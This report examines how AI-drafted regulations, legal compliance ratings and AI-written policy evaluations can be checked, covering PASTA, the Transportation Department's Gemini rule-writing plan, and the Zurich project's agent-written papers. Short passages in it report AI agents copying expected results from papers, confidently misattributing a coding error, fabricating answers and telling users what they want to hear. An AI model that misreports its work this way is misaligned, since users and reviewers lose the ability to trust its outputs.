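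A second, independent search can be used to estimate how much is still missing, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by marking some fish, releasing them and fishing again. For programmes that let unemployed people start a business while receiving benefits, the lawyers listed ten states and STARA found 14, with nine in common. Since STARA found nine of the lawyers' ten, it probably finds about 90% of such programmes, which puts the total at about 14/0.9, or 15.6. The two lists together contain 15 states, so at most about one is likely to be missing. This assumes that the two searches miss different things, and the estimate is too low if both miss the same provision, perhaps because it is oddly worded.

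Searching all fifty states for one question takes STARA about 3.3 hours of computing time, so a second search can take far less work than rereading everything. Analysts can also avoid asking the system for comparisons. The OECD's *Exploring the use of LLMs in policy tasks* (2024) describes an assistant that handles only questions whose answer a document states explicitly, and shows that document beside its response. It does not combine sources. This makes its answers easy to check, but analysts have to make comparisons themselves.

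### PASTA: rating compliance

Policy staff and companies also ask whether a particular AI system complies with a law, and answering takes more judgment than reading a clause. In *PASTA*, Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026) built a tool that compares a developer's written description of a system with five laws and bills, including the EU AI Act and California's consumer privacy law. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rates one section of the description against one article of a law at a time, from 0 (full compliance) to 5 (critical violation).

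The researchers hired three lawyers at $50 an hour to rate 324 of these pairs. Each lawyer took 8.7 hours on average and cost about $435. PASTA rates about 2,204 pairs to assess a system against all five laws, which takes under two minutes and costs about $3. At the lawyers' pace, rating that many pairs would take one lawyer about 59 hours and cost almost $3,000.

PASTA's violation ratings correlated at 0.626 with the median of the lawyers' ratings, where 1 means that both ranked the pairs in the same order. The correlation was 0.761 for a second rating, of how relevant each section was to each article. PASTA's violation score was within one point of the lawyers' in 94% of cases. But most pairs involved little or no violation, so a tool that rated everything 0 would also have come within one point much of the time.

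The lawyers' agreement with one another on violations was only 0.594 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.625 when PASTA was included as a fourth rater. PASTA therefore agrees with the lawyers about as well as another lawyer would, on a question where lawyers often differ. However, it tended to underrate severe violations. In a compliance check, this is the less cautious mistake, because a developer may release a system that breaks the law, although Yang and colleagues interpret it as caution.

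The study provides less evidence about violations that PASTA misses. To save money, the tool first discards pairs that look irrelevant, which cut the number from 4,907 to 2,204. Any violation in a discarded pair would not appear in its report. For the comparison with the lawyers, the researchers chose the sections of the descriptions that PASTA had rated as the worst violations on average. If PASTA had wrongly cleared a section, the lawyers would probably never have seen it.

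### Results from stronger models

Mistral-7B was small even when the Purdue team used it, and newer models do much better on a single law. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, wrote 110 questions about the EU AI Act, each with a list of points that a correct answer must include. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a basic retriever, covered every point on 89% of the questions. The Purdue team used different questions, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they suggest that errors about one well-known law have become fairly uncommon.

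Many of the remaining errors are omissions. One question asked when a company may process sensitive personal data to correct bias in a high-risk system, and the answers often left out that the company must also comply with data protection law. Across all eight systems tested, 31% of answers to questions rated hard missed at least one point, compared with about 16% of answers to the other questions. Most of this gap seems to come from the number of points each answer had to cover, since the gap was no longer statistically significant once Virgolin and colleagues accounted for that number. Almost all answers (99%) passed the check for professional tone, so readers can't use tone to judge accuracy.

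Small error rates add up in a comparison, as they do in a long reference list. If errors are independent, a model that gets each jurisdiction right 89% of the time will get a table of thirty jurisdictions entirely right only 3% of the time. At 99% accuracy per jurisdiction, that rises to 74%. Accuracy can be far lower for less well-documented facts. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) asked freely downloadable models for national statistics on subjects such as computing capacity, and even the most accurate model made up 61% of its answers.

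Finding the right documents also remains difficult. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) used a model from OpenAI's GPT-6 family to search 3,653 AI policy documents. The system can search up to four times for each question, and a separate step removes statements that the cited passages do not support. On average it found 83% of the relevant passages, and 78% for questions that compared bills. It found 99% in a different test on contracts and privacy policies, where it did not have to work out which laws were relevant. The gap somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because the policy questions had about 15 relevant passages each and the researchers counted only the first 15 results, so questions with more than 15 relevant passages could not reach 100%.

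Checking each statement also reduced omissions, because the system searches again when a statement lacks support and often finds something new. Without the check, the share of relevant passages found fell from 83% to 76.5%. AI can therefore help find omissions as well as false statements, although Gaikwad and colleagues measured only whether the system found the passages, not how accurate its answers were.

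They also watched 24 people use the system to study two AI bills. Every answer had citations, and clicking one opened the relevant passage. The citations made some participants trust the answers more, but few used them to check anything. One participant described them as a way to "cross-check and cross-verify the sources" but said, "I have not checked the sources here."

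## The US Transportation Department's AI-drafted rules: legal review

A draft rule is harder to check than a statement about an existing law, which anyone can compare with the law's text. Lawyers have to predict how companies and judges will read the draft and how it will fit with other laws. In January 2026 the news outlet ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Gemini, Google's language model, write most of its draft rules. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains that carry toxic chemicals.

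Officials had presented the plan to more than 100 employees in December 2025. One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. At a meeting in January, Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should be ready for White House review 30 days after someone has the idea. According to notes of the meeting, he said the department didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one, and told attendees, "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone."

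For the demonstration, the presenter took a topic from the audience and typed keywords into Gemini. It produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency proposes a rule and explains why. One employee recalled that the draft seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the only legally binding part. Courts read the agency's reasons in the preamble to decide whether a rule is lawful, but another employee recalled the presenter calling most of a rule's preamble "word salad".

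Several alarmed employees told ProPublica that rule writing takes knowledge of the subject, the statutes and the case law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. One thought the staff's job would become proofreading. Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to "having a high school intern that's doing your rulemaking". The department had lost more than 100 attorneys since President Trump returned to office.

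The department has a case for speed. Complex regulations can take years to write, and people can die in the meantime. If a new braking rule would prevent 20 deaths a year, every six months spent drafting it means ten more deaths. Much of a preamble is routine, such as the history of earlier rules, and a model can draft it well. "Good enough" is also close to the legal standard. Courts ask whether a rule is "reasonable and reasonably explained" (Ascher, 2026, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*), and they do not require the best possible rule. But Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, strongly opposes the plan and warns that courts often go through a rule's reasoning line by line.

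Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the department has gone. ProPublica reported that it had already used AI to draft a then-unpublished Federal Aviation Administration rule. However, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT AI Strategy Part III Compliance Plan* (2025) acknowledged that the department lacked some of the technical capabilities needed to use AI at scale, and two White House technology officials doubted its claim to be leading the government. Attention has since widened to other agencies. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, which carries a Bloomberg Law story, says that several are using or testing AI, mainly to handle public comments, and that former officials warn courts may overturn the results. In July 2026, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) described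 growing concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

Legislators had earlier tried using AI to draft bills about AI. In January 2023, Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold introduced a bill, drafted with ChatGPT's help, to regulate models like ChatGPT. Later that year, members of Costa Rica's legislature filed an AI bill that they had asked ChatGPT to write. Both were single bills that went to legislatures for debate, whereas the Transportation Department wanted to produce many rules.

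### How long each check takes

A major US rule goes through several reviews after drafting. The times below are either typical durations or legal limits, and they vary a lot.

| Stage | Who checks | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Agency review | The agency's lawyers, economists and technical staff | Weeks to months |
| White House review | The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs | Up to 90 days, with extensions |
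| Public comment | Anyone | Usually 30 to 60 days |
| Final draft | Agency staff, who must answer the significant comments | Months |
| Second White House review | The same office | Up to 90 days again |
| Litigation | Judges, if someone sues | Months to years |

Even a procedural rule can take most of a year. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) published a rule on its own procedures for rulemaking, guidance and enforcement on 27 April 2026, 346 days after proposing it.

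Public comment is a limited check on errors. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, says that agencies essentially finish their rules before asking for comments, and that interest groups comment mainly to preserve arguments for a later lawsuit. Agencies also sometimes skip public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* (2025) reports that the Trump administration has done so repeatedly, including for a rule on how much water showerheads may use. When an agency skips comment, a court may be the first outsider to examine the rule.

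In a hypothetical example, a rule takes 22 months: six for the first draft, two for agency review, three for White House review, two for public comment, six for the final draft and three for a second White House review. If Gemini writes the first draft in 20 minutes, the total falls by 27%, to 16 months. If the final draft also took no time, the total would be ten months, but much of that stage is spent reading comments and deciding what to change.

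Saving six months on one rule is a real benefit, but if the agency uses the saved time to write many more rules, its lawyers may not have time to review them all carefully. Suppose the lawyers have 20,000 hours a year for review, and a careful review of one draft takes 400 hours. They can review 50 drafts a year. If staff send them 200, they can let 150 wait or spend 100 hours on each. Under the detection formula in Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's model of delegation, a team that catches 80% of serious errors in 400 hours catches only 33% in 100 hours. If every draft has one serious error, 10 errors get through when the lawyers review 50 drafts carefully, and 134, about thirteen times as many, get through when they rush 200.

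*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an essay on a Harvard law journal's site, therefore argues that an agency should produce only as much AI text as its staff can review. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office then associated with Elon Musk, planned the opposite. *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, by Ascher and Lewis, reports that DOGE's 2025 proposal to repeal half of all federal regulations with AI allowed a person 12 minutes to review each AI-written repeal. At 250 words a minute, a person can read 3,000 words in that time, but final rules often run to hundreds of pages. DOGE also allowed a hundredth of a second per public comment, or about 17 minutes for 100,000 comments.

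### A legal review of the sample clause

Reviewing a single sentence can take a lawyer most of a day. The sample memo's bill would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its draft clause reads: "A developer shall publish a report of any critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it." California's SB 53 imposes a similar duty, so a lawyer would probably start by comparing the two.

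Congress can regulate companies that sell AI models across state lines, so it could probably enact the clause. An agency would need a statute that gives it the power to issue the same sentence as a rule. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges decide what such a statute allows without deferring to the agency's reading. The word "publish" adds another risk, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report on how they handle content such as hate speech. A duty to state the facts of an incident is easier to defend, and a duty to report them privately to an agency, as under SB 53, is easier still.

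The lawyer would then ask who counts as a developer. Companies often *fine-tune* a model, which means training an existing model further for some purpose, and they may do this to a model that another company built. The clause does not address whether fine-tuning counts towards the 10^26 operations, or whose operations to add up. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning that the developer applies. It also defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on the model. The two texts give different answers in these invented cases:

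| Case | Total operations | Sample clause | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Unclear | Covers A |
| A trains with 9 × 10^25, and company B fine-tunes with 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Unclear | Probably covers neither |
| A trains with 2 × 10^26, and a hospital fine-tunes with 10^20 | Just over 2 × 10^26 | Covers A and perhaps the hospital | Covers A |

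In the second case, the finished model is over the threshold, but neither company used enough computing power on its own to reach it. A drafter who copied California's definitions would copy this gap too. In the third case, the sample clause might make a hospital publish incident reports because it adapted someone else's model.

The drafters could quickly supply the missing definition of "critical safety incident" by referring to California's. But California may soon change its law, so the clause would have to specify whether the federal duty changes with it or keeps the wording of a particular date. Otherwise, a court would have to decide. An AI can also cite a section that has since been renumbered, or a subsection that it has deleted from its own draft. Software can find references to missing sections, but a person has to check that the other references lead to the right ones.

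Conflicts with other laws are harder to find, because the lawyer has to know which laws to look at. A company could obey both the clause and SB 53 by reporting privately to California and publishing a federal report, but publication would defeat the confidentiality that California gives those reports. The White House's March 2026 framework calls for federal law to displace state AI regulation, according to the National Law Review, but a court would hesitate to read that into a clause that does not mention state law. A report published within 15 days could also expose a criminal investigation. When the Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring companies to disclose serious cyber incidents in 2023, it let the Attorney General delay a disclosure that would endanger national security or public safety, but the sample clause has no such exception.

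A rule can fail in court because it is vague, even if the agency had the power to make it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) in a dispute over teen pregnancy grants repeats the usual test, which is whether people can identify "with ascertainable certainty" what an agency expects of them. Laws passed by Congress face a related test under the Constitution. Suppose an automated alert goes off on 1 March, an engineer recognises the problem on 5 March, and an investigation confirms it on 20 March. A deadline of 15 days from "discovering" the problem could fall on 16 March, 20 March or 4 April, depending on which event counts as discovery. California's SB 53 also counts 15 days from discovery, so its wording does not solve this problem.

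The lawyer could again look to SB 53 for the missing enforcer and penalty. Under that law, only California's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue), although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents. A lawyer would ask whether Congress wants that difference. The duty also can't be enforced unless someone learns of an unreported incident, and SB 53 helps with this by protecting employees who report dangers.

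Finally, the lawyer would look for ways a company could avoid the clause. The company could stop training just below 10^26 operations, or split the training between two subsidiaries. It could investigate alerts slowly and so "discover" fewer incidents. Because the clause does not specify what a report must contain, the company could also publish a single sentence saying that an incident occurred. SB 53, by contrast, requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model.

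A revised clause might read:

> A person that has used more than 10^26 operations to train an AI model shall publish a report of any critical safety incident involving that model within 15 days after an employee has reasonable grounds to believe the incident occurred. In counting operations, the person shall include those of its affiliates and any it used for fine-tuning. The report shall state the incident's date, its known causes and any harm. The person may withhold details whose publication would create a security risk but shall give them to the Department of Commerce.

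This version is nearly five times as long and fixes several of the problems. It still needs a penalty, a rule about state laws, and definitions of "affiliate" and "critical safety incident". Defining an incident is as much a policy choice as a legal one. "Reasonable grounds" is also open to argument, though courts have long experience with the phrase. Legal review can make the clause clear and enforceable, but it doesn't establish whether the clause would reduce incidents.

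### The ruling on studies that appear not to exist

Litigation is a stronger check than agency review, because the people checking want to find errors. In August 2026 it exposed bad citations behind a US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) policy. Congress funds grants to reduce teen pregnancy and reserves 75% of the money for repeating approaches that rigorous evaluation has proved effective. On 23 June HHS issued funding notices that required every grantee to teach "body literacy", meaning an understanding of how a healthy body works. The notices cited seven studies on the subject.

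Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the groups that sued, checked all seven articles and described the results in a sworn declaration, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). Two of the articles appeared to be invented. Three others named real authors but credited their work to journals that had not published it. The real articles with similar titles did not support the claims either. One was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners, but HHS had cited it on adolescents' decisions. At the rate estimated for South Africa's reference list, HHS could have checked all seven in about 80 minutes.

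Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the studies "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions" they were cited for, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He inferred this from the kind of errors and did not find that anyone at HHS had used AI. The word "appear" fits a ruling made early in a case. Two of the seven articles could not be traced and three were attributed to the wrong journals, which makes AI a likely explanation, although careless people also mix up journals. Crosscheck's summary overstates the ruling by writing that the judge "found" that HHS had built its policy on citations that do not exist. It also attributes a quotation about the grants to the appeals court for the District of Columbia, but the opinion attributes it to the Ninth Circuit.

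The judge concluded that the policy was "likely arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision that an agency has not reasoned through or adequately explained. That conclusion did not depend on whether HHS had used AI. One of his grounds was vagueness, because the notices told grantees to avoid "normalizing" sexual activity among minors but did not define the word. Seven real citations would not have fixed that problem. He also noted that body literacy seemed incompatible with the requirement to fund proven programmes, since HHS acknowledged that there were almost no standards for teaching it.

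*Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) blocked the policy only until a final ruling. The order came 36 days after the plaintiffs sued and 57 days after the notices appeared, which is very fast for a court. But the judge declined to restore grants that HHS had already ended, because he was unsure whether that claim belonged in a different court. The case also shows that losing in court can do little to deter an agency. In October 2025 another judge had struck down an earlier HHS notice for vagueness and lack of explanation, but the June 2026 notices brought back several of its requirements.

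Courts can review a rule only if someone challenges it. If people sued over one rule in ten, and courts caught 90% of the serious errors in those rules, they would catch 9% overall. The real share may be higher because people are more likely to challenge bad rules, but some bad rules draw few lawsuits. A company will not sue over a rule that wrongly relaxes its safety duties, and the passengers the rule endangers do not know which of them will be hurt until an accident happens. Unions and safety groups sometimes sue on passengers' behalf if they can show a court that the rule harms their members.

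### Minimum standards for agencies

Ascher and Lewis argue that existing law limits how much of a rule an agency can leave to AI. They derive four duties from the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs most federal rulemaking, and from the Constitution's guarantee of due process.

The first duty is to justify the tool. Courts already require an agency that relies on a mathematical model to explain its assumptions and defend its method. By analogy, an agency that relies on a language model should explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it validated the answers and why it trusts them. Second, officials must do the reasoning themselves, because the statute requires them to consider the relevant material before they act. Third, they must consider significant public comments. An appeals court has warned that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may violate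 this duty, and an AI's summaries could be skewed too. Last, officials must keep an open mind. Ascher and Lewis know of no case in which anyone has proved that an official's mind was closed, but they think a model prompted to defend a decision might be unable to change course.

No court has yet adopted these standards as a set. They are strongest against an agency that approves AI drafts without reading them, and Ascher and Lewis concede that few agencies may work that way. DOGE's former general counsel has said that agencies still need human lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work. Agencies have also long delegated the reading and summarising of comments to contractors. The law's requirements are less clear when a lawyer spends two days editing an AI's draft. Ascher thinks adequate oversight could take about as much human work as an ordinary rule does. If he is right, the department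 would get its first drafts faster but save little labour.

The standards also depend on someone finding out that the agency used AI. Ascher suggests asking about it in public comments, because an agency probably has to give a reasoned reply to arguments for disclosure even where the law does not clearly require it. But in the HHS case, the plaintiffs found the errors by reading the notices, and nobody had to prove what had caused the errors.

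### AI as a reviewer of drafts

If lawyers' time is the bottleneck, agencies could use AI to review drafts as well as write them. *Some First Principles* suggests having models argue against a proposal and look for its weaknesses. This is safer than having AI write the rule, because a lawyer can check each criticism separately. If one criticism is that "discovering" has three possible meanings, the lawyer can confirm this in a minute. The lawyer learns much less from an AI review that finds no problems.

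The essay likewise says that a lawyer can check a model's conclusion that a rule is consistent with one court decision by reading the decision, but checking that the rule is consistent with all relevant decisions takes about as much work as doing the research. It advises against using AI for a task when checking the answer takes as much work as doing the task.

The evidence on how well current models find drafting errors is mostly indirect. In the tests on existing laws, PASTA and GPT-5.5 did well overall, but PASTA tended to underrate severe violations and GPT-5.5 sometimes left out required points. A current model would therefore probably notice that the sample clause lacks a definition and a penalty, since both gaps are visible in the text. It is more likely to miss a conflict with a law it hasn't been given, or a loophole that depends on how AI companies organise their training.

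Running the review several times helps with some errors. If a model spots a defect in 70% of runs, and the runs are independent, at least one of three runs will catch it 97% of the time. But if the model has an old copy of a state law, every run will miss the same conflict. The wording of the request also matters. Models tend to tell users what they want to hear, so a lawyer who asks for the strongest objections to a clause will probably get a better review than one who asks for confirmation that it is sound. The essay therefore recommends that reviewers see the prompts behind any AI output.

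False alarms also take up lawyers' time. If a model produces 40 objections to a draft and a lawyer needs 15 minutes to assess each, the review takes ten hours, even if only five of the objections matter. That may still be worthwhile for a safety rule, but an agency that generates 200 drafts a year would spend 2,000 hours assessing objections.

An agency could measure how well a model does this work before relying on it. The essay proposes having models summarise the comments on past rules and comparing the summaries with the agency's own analysis. The same method would work for legal defects. Lawyers could insert errors into old drafts, such as a missing definition or a wrong cross-reference, and count how many the model finds and how many false alarms it raises. They could also test it on rules that courts have since struck down, as long as the rulings came after the model's training and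 so could not be in its training data. Because the lawyers would know which errors they had inserted, a test on a few dozen drafts could give a detection rate within weeks, whereas waiting for courts to find the errors in new rules would take years.

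## A thousand AI-written evaluations of past policies: checking causal claims

Legal review can establish that a rule is clear and enforceable, but not that it works. For a policy already in force, researchers can compare what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without the policy (the *counterfactual*). These estimates are open to dispute, but they are easier to check than a prediction about a policy that nobody has adopted.

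In February 2026, David Yanagizawa-Drott of the University of Zurich launched the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project, in which AI agents do this kind of research from start to finish. Its rationale is that the world probably has millions of policies and that most have never been rigorously evaluated. By mid-April the agents had written 1,000 papers.

Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* describes a system in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, picks a research question, downloads public data, writes and runs the statistical code, and drafts the paper. If it can't get the data, it has to switch to another question. Eleven models from seven companies rank ideas, audit code and write journal-style referee reports, though different models can share blind spots. The lab also reruns the code and scans it for fabricated data. A paper that fails these tests loses points in the tournament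 that ranks the papers.

The lab warns in a disclaimer, quoted in the catalogue entry *Project APE* (2026), that nobody has peer-reviewed the papers and that they "should not be used for evidence-based policy making".

### What the tournament scores mean

In the tournament, AI-written papers compete against human papers from leading economics journals. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small language model, reads two papers at a time and picks the one it judges better. The lab hides which paper an AI wrote. It also runs each comparison twice with the order swapped, because models can favour whichever paper comes first.

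Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, collected the scores on 13 April 2026. The 981 AI papers that had played matches had an average Elo rating of 1263, and the 41 human papers averaged 1743. Elo ratings come from chess. Players gain points when they win and lose points when they lose, and a surprising result moves more points. On the usual scale, the gap between two ratings gives the probability that the higher-rated player wins:

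P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The gap here is 480 points, so P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−1.2)) ≈ 0.94. A human paper with the average human rating should therefore beat an AI paper with the average AI rating about 94% of the time. This fits the project's earlier match results. AI papers had won 3.5% of their matches against human papers at launch, according to Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026), and between 4.7% and 7.6% by early March.

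The 94% loss rate measures how often the AI papers lost to human papers, not how many AI papers are wrong. The human papers come from some of the most selective journals in economics, and most reports that governments commission would probably lose to them too. The lab also tells the judge to reward new questions that challenge conventional wisdom, but a city deciding whether to copy its neighbour's parking policy could use a paper that estimated the effect correctly, even if its question was not new.

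Zampa also tested whether the agents do better on well-studied topics. He compared each paper's abstract with about 1.7 million economics abstracts and measured how similar the closest 100 were. AI papers that were one standard deviation closer to existing research scored 45 Elo points higher on average. This modest advantage would raise an average AI paper's chance of beating an average human paper from 6% to just under 8%.

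The judge may prefer familiar topics. Zampa thinks this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because such a judge should also favour human papers on familiar topics, and he found no clear sign of that. But he had only 41 human papers, and his estimate for them was 11 points with a confidence interval from −34 to 56, so the true effect could be as large as it is for AI papers. If the agents really are weaker on unfamiliar topics, they will be least useful for new kinds of policy, including most AI regulation.

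### Three checks on one estimate

In an invented example, state A raises its minimum wage in January 2024 and neighbouring state B does not. The table gives the share of teenagers with jobs.

| | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 30% | 31% | +1 |
| State B | 28% | 31% | +3 |

Teenage employment rose in state A after the increase, but it rose more in state B. If it would otherwise have risen by the same amount in both states, the higher minimum wage reduced teenage employment in A by two percentage points: (31 − 30) − (31 − 28) = −2. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*.

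The easiest check is to rerun the code on the same data and see whether it gives −2 again, which usually takes minutes or a few hours. This catches missing files and miscopied numbers, but it doesn't catch mistakes in the code, because they produce the same wrong answer every time.

Reading the code and data for errors takes longer. Suppose the 2024 file for state B accidentally includes 20-year-olds, who are more likely to have jobs. After a reviewer removes them, B's figure for 2024 drops to 30%, and the estimated effect shrinks from −2 to −1.

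Someone also has to judge whether B is a good guide to what would have happened in A without the policy. Suppose a theme park opened in B in 2024 and hired enough teenagers to raise their employment rate by one point. Without the park, the rate in B would have risen by one point, as it did in A, and the estimated effect would be zero. Another economist might object that many of those teenagers would have found other jobs. Reviewers can check whether the two states' rates moved together in earlier years, but even ten years of similar trends can't rule out that something else changed in 2024.

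The Zurich project depends heavily on this kind of judgment. In *AI One-Shot Papers*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) found that 64.2% of 592 project papers used difference-in-differences or a close relative. Only about 35% of comparable working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a large American research network, mention the method. The method is easy to run but takes a lot of care and discretion to use well.

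### Rerunning the code

Checking whether a published result can be reproduced costs about $365 per study at ten leading economics journals, and about $750 at the American Economic Association. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, and tested whether AI could help with such checks. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published paper with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for errors and propose further tests.

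Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT as they liked. In the AI-led teams, the researchers were supposed to pass files to ChatGPT and rely on its analysis without studying the paper, data or code themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
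| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The teams worked between February and November 2024, mainly with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the 37% is out of date. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents, giving them the data and code from 54 papers and no human help. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the individual results right and reproduced every tested result in 78% of the papers. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored lower, at 62.1% and 35.8%, partly because it often could not get the original code to run.

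Both studies mostly used results that people had already reproduced, so they measure how well teams and agents can rerun working code, not how often published research holds up.

Alizadeh and colleagues also included ten results that nobody could reproduce because the files lacked data or code. Both agents always recognised this when they had only the files. When the researchers added the published paper, Claude Code got 11 of 30 attempts wrong, and the agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper. A policy office that uses an agent to rerun an analysis should therefore hide the original results from it until it has finished.

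An agent can also write new code from the paper's description of its methods. This is a stronger check because new code is less likely to repeat a mistake in the old code. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 48 papers whose results people had already reproduced. For the three best agents, the new estimate had the same sign as the original more than 85% of the time and fell within the original's 95% confidence interval more than 70% of the time.

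A mismatch does not always mean the original is wrong. Many mismatches arose because the paper left out a detail, such as which observations the researchers had dropped. Finding out which details matter is still useful, and an AI-written paper could describe its analysis in full with almost no extra work.

### Finding errors in code and data

The human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as the AI-assisted teams. Brodeur and colleagues counted an error as major if it could affect a paper's conclusions, such as a wrongly defined key variable in the code. They suggest that some people using ChatGPT may have relied on it too much, but they did not establish the cause.

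Even the human-only teams missed most errors. Across all 103 teams, the average team missed about 85% of the known errors in its paper. The adjusted differences between the groups imply that human-only teams missed roughly 78% and AI-led teams roughly 93%. The teams had about three members each, all researchers or graduate students. They knew they were supposed to look for mistakes, but they also had other tasks to finish and no reward for finding more.

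At that pace, checking 1,000 papers would take 21,000 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work for one person. It would still leave most errors uncorrected. Newer agents are probably better at checking than GPT-4 was, but Alizadeh and colleagues tested reproduction, so their results do not show how much better.

The economist Scott Cunningham uses Claude Code in his research. According to Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, a collection of summaries of his newsletter, his code once compared groups at a single point in time when it should have compared how they changed. In the two-state example, this mistake would give an effect of 31 − 31 = 0 instead of −2. Claude confidently attributed the error to other parts of the code. Cunningham found the real problem because he knew two methods should have given the same answer and they didn't.

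Cunningham also checks code by having agents write the same analysis separately in three programming languages and comparing the results to several digits. If the agents make different mistakes in each language, the results will differ. The comparison can't catch a mistake in the instructions, which all three versions would share, and it works poorly for methods that involve random numbers.

The choice of software can also cause large differences. Cunningham had Claude Code run one statistical method on the same data with the same settings in six software packages, and the estimated effect ranged from 0 to 2.38. The packages handled the control variables differently. Anyone who checked one of these estimates by rerunning it in the same package would get the same number and might conclude that the result was reliable.

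### Judging the comparison

In another experiment, Cunningham gave 300 AI agents the same data and asked them to estimate how minimum wages affect employment. Some agents first read a summary of four studies that had found job losses. Others read a summary of four studies that had found little or no effect, and the rest read neither summary.

Cunningham (2026) explains in *Claude Code 45* that he allowed the first 150 agents only one method, which compares states that have raised their minimum wage with states that have not yet. The spread of estimates was about the same in all three groups. He then let another 150 agents choose among three methods, including an older one that can also use states that have already raised their minimum wage as the comparison.

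The agents that had read about job losses chose the older method about 24 percentage points more often than the others, and their estimates were more negative on average. Cunningham attributes the difference in estimates mainly to two choices that the older method allows. These agents covered longer periods, including years when a federal increase affected every state, and they measured the size of each increase instead of just whether there had been one.

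Rerunning the code would not reveal this, and a reviewer looking for coding errors might find none. Cunningham does not call the different estimates wrong, because studies of different years and states measure different effects. But a minister who read only one of these papers would not know that the answer depended partly on what the agent had read beforehand.

Asking an expert doesn't settle the matter either. Cunningham cites a 2015 survey of economists in which 26% agreed that gradually raising the federal minimum wage would lower employment, 24% disagreed and 38% were uncertain.

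Human researchers' views can influence their results too. The blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science (2026) discusses a study by Borjas and Breznau in which 71 teams used the same data to estimate how immigration affects public support for welfare programmes. Teams that favoured immigration estimated more positive effects than teams that opposed it, because they set up their statistical models differently.

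An office can find out how much such choices matter by having 50 AI agents analyse the same data with different instructions and comparing their estimates. Using 50 human teams would be far too expensive. Cunningham made such a comparison on a small scale, with 15 estimates of one policy's effect. The standard deviation across the estimates was 2.4 times the average reported standard error, so a reader of any one analysis would have been far too confident in its result. If nearly all the estimates agree on the direction of the effect, the choice of method matters less, although every agent could still be making the same bad assumption.

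### Signs of selective reporting

Researchers sometimes try many analyses and report only the ones that give a striking result, a practice known as *p-hacking*. By convention, a result is statistically significant if the estimate is at least about twice its standard error. If researchers keep adjusting an analysis until it passes this threshold, a suspicious number of estimates will be just over twice their standard errors.

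In March 2026 Cunningham looked for this pattern in all 651 papers the Zurich project had published by then, as he describes in Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35*. He found a spike at 2 and concluded that the agents were p-hacking. Three days later, after a reader's question, he withdrew the claim. He had calculated the ratios from rounded numbers in the papers' tables, and the rounding had created the spike.

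Suppose an estimate is 0.0151 and its standard error is 0.0149. Their ratio is about 1, which is far from significant. But a table that rounds to two decimal places shows them as 0.02 and 0.01, so the ratio computed from the table is exactly 2. When Cunningham dropped the ratios of exactly 2, his measure of bunching fell from 1.52 to 1.02, where 1 means no bunching.

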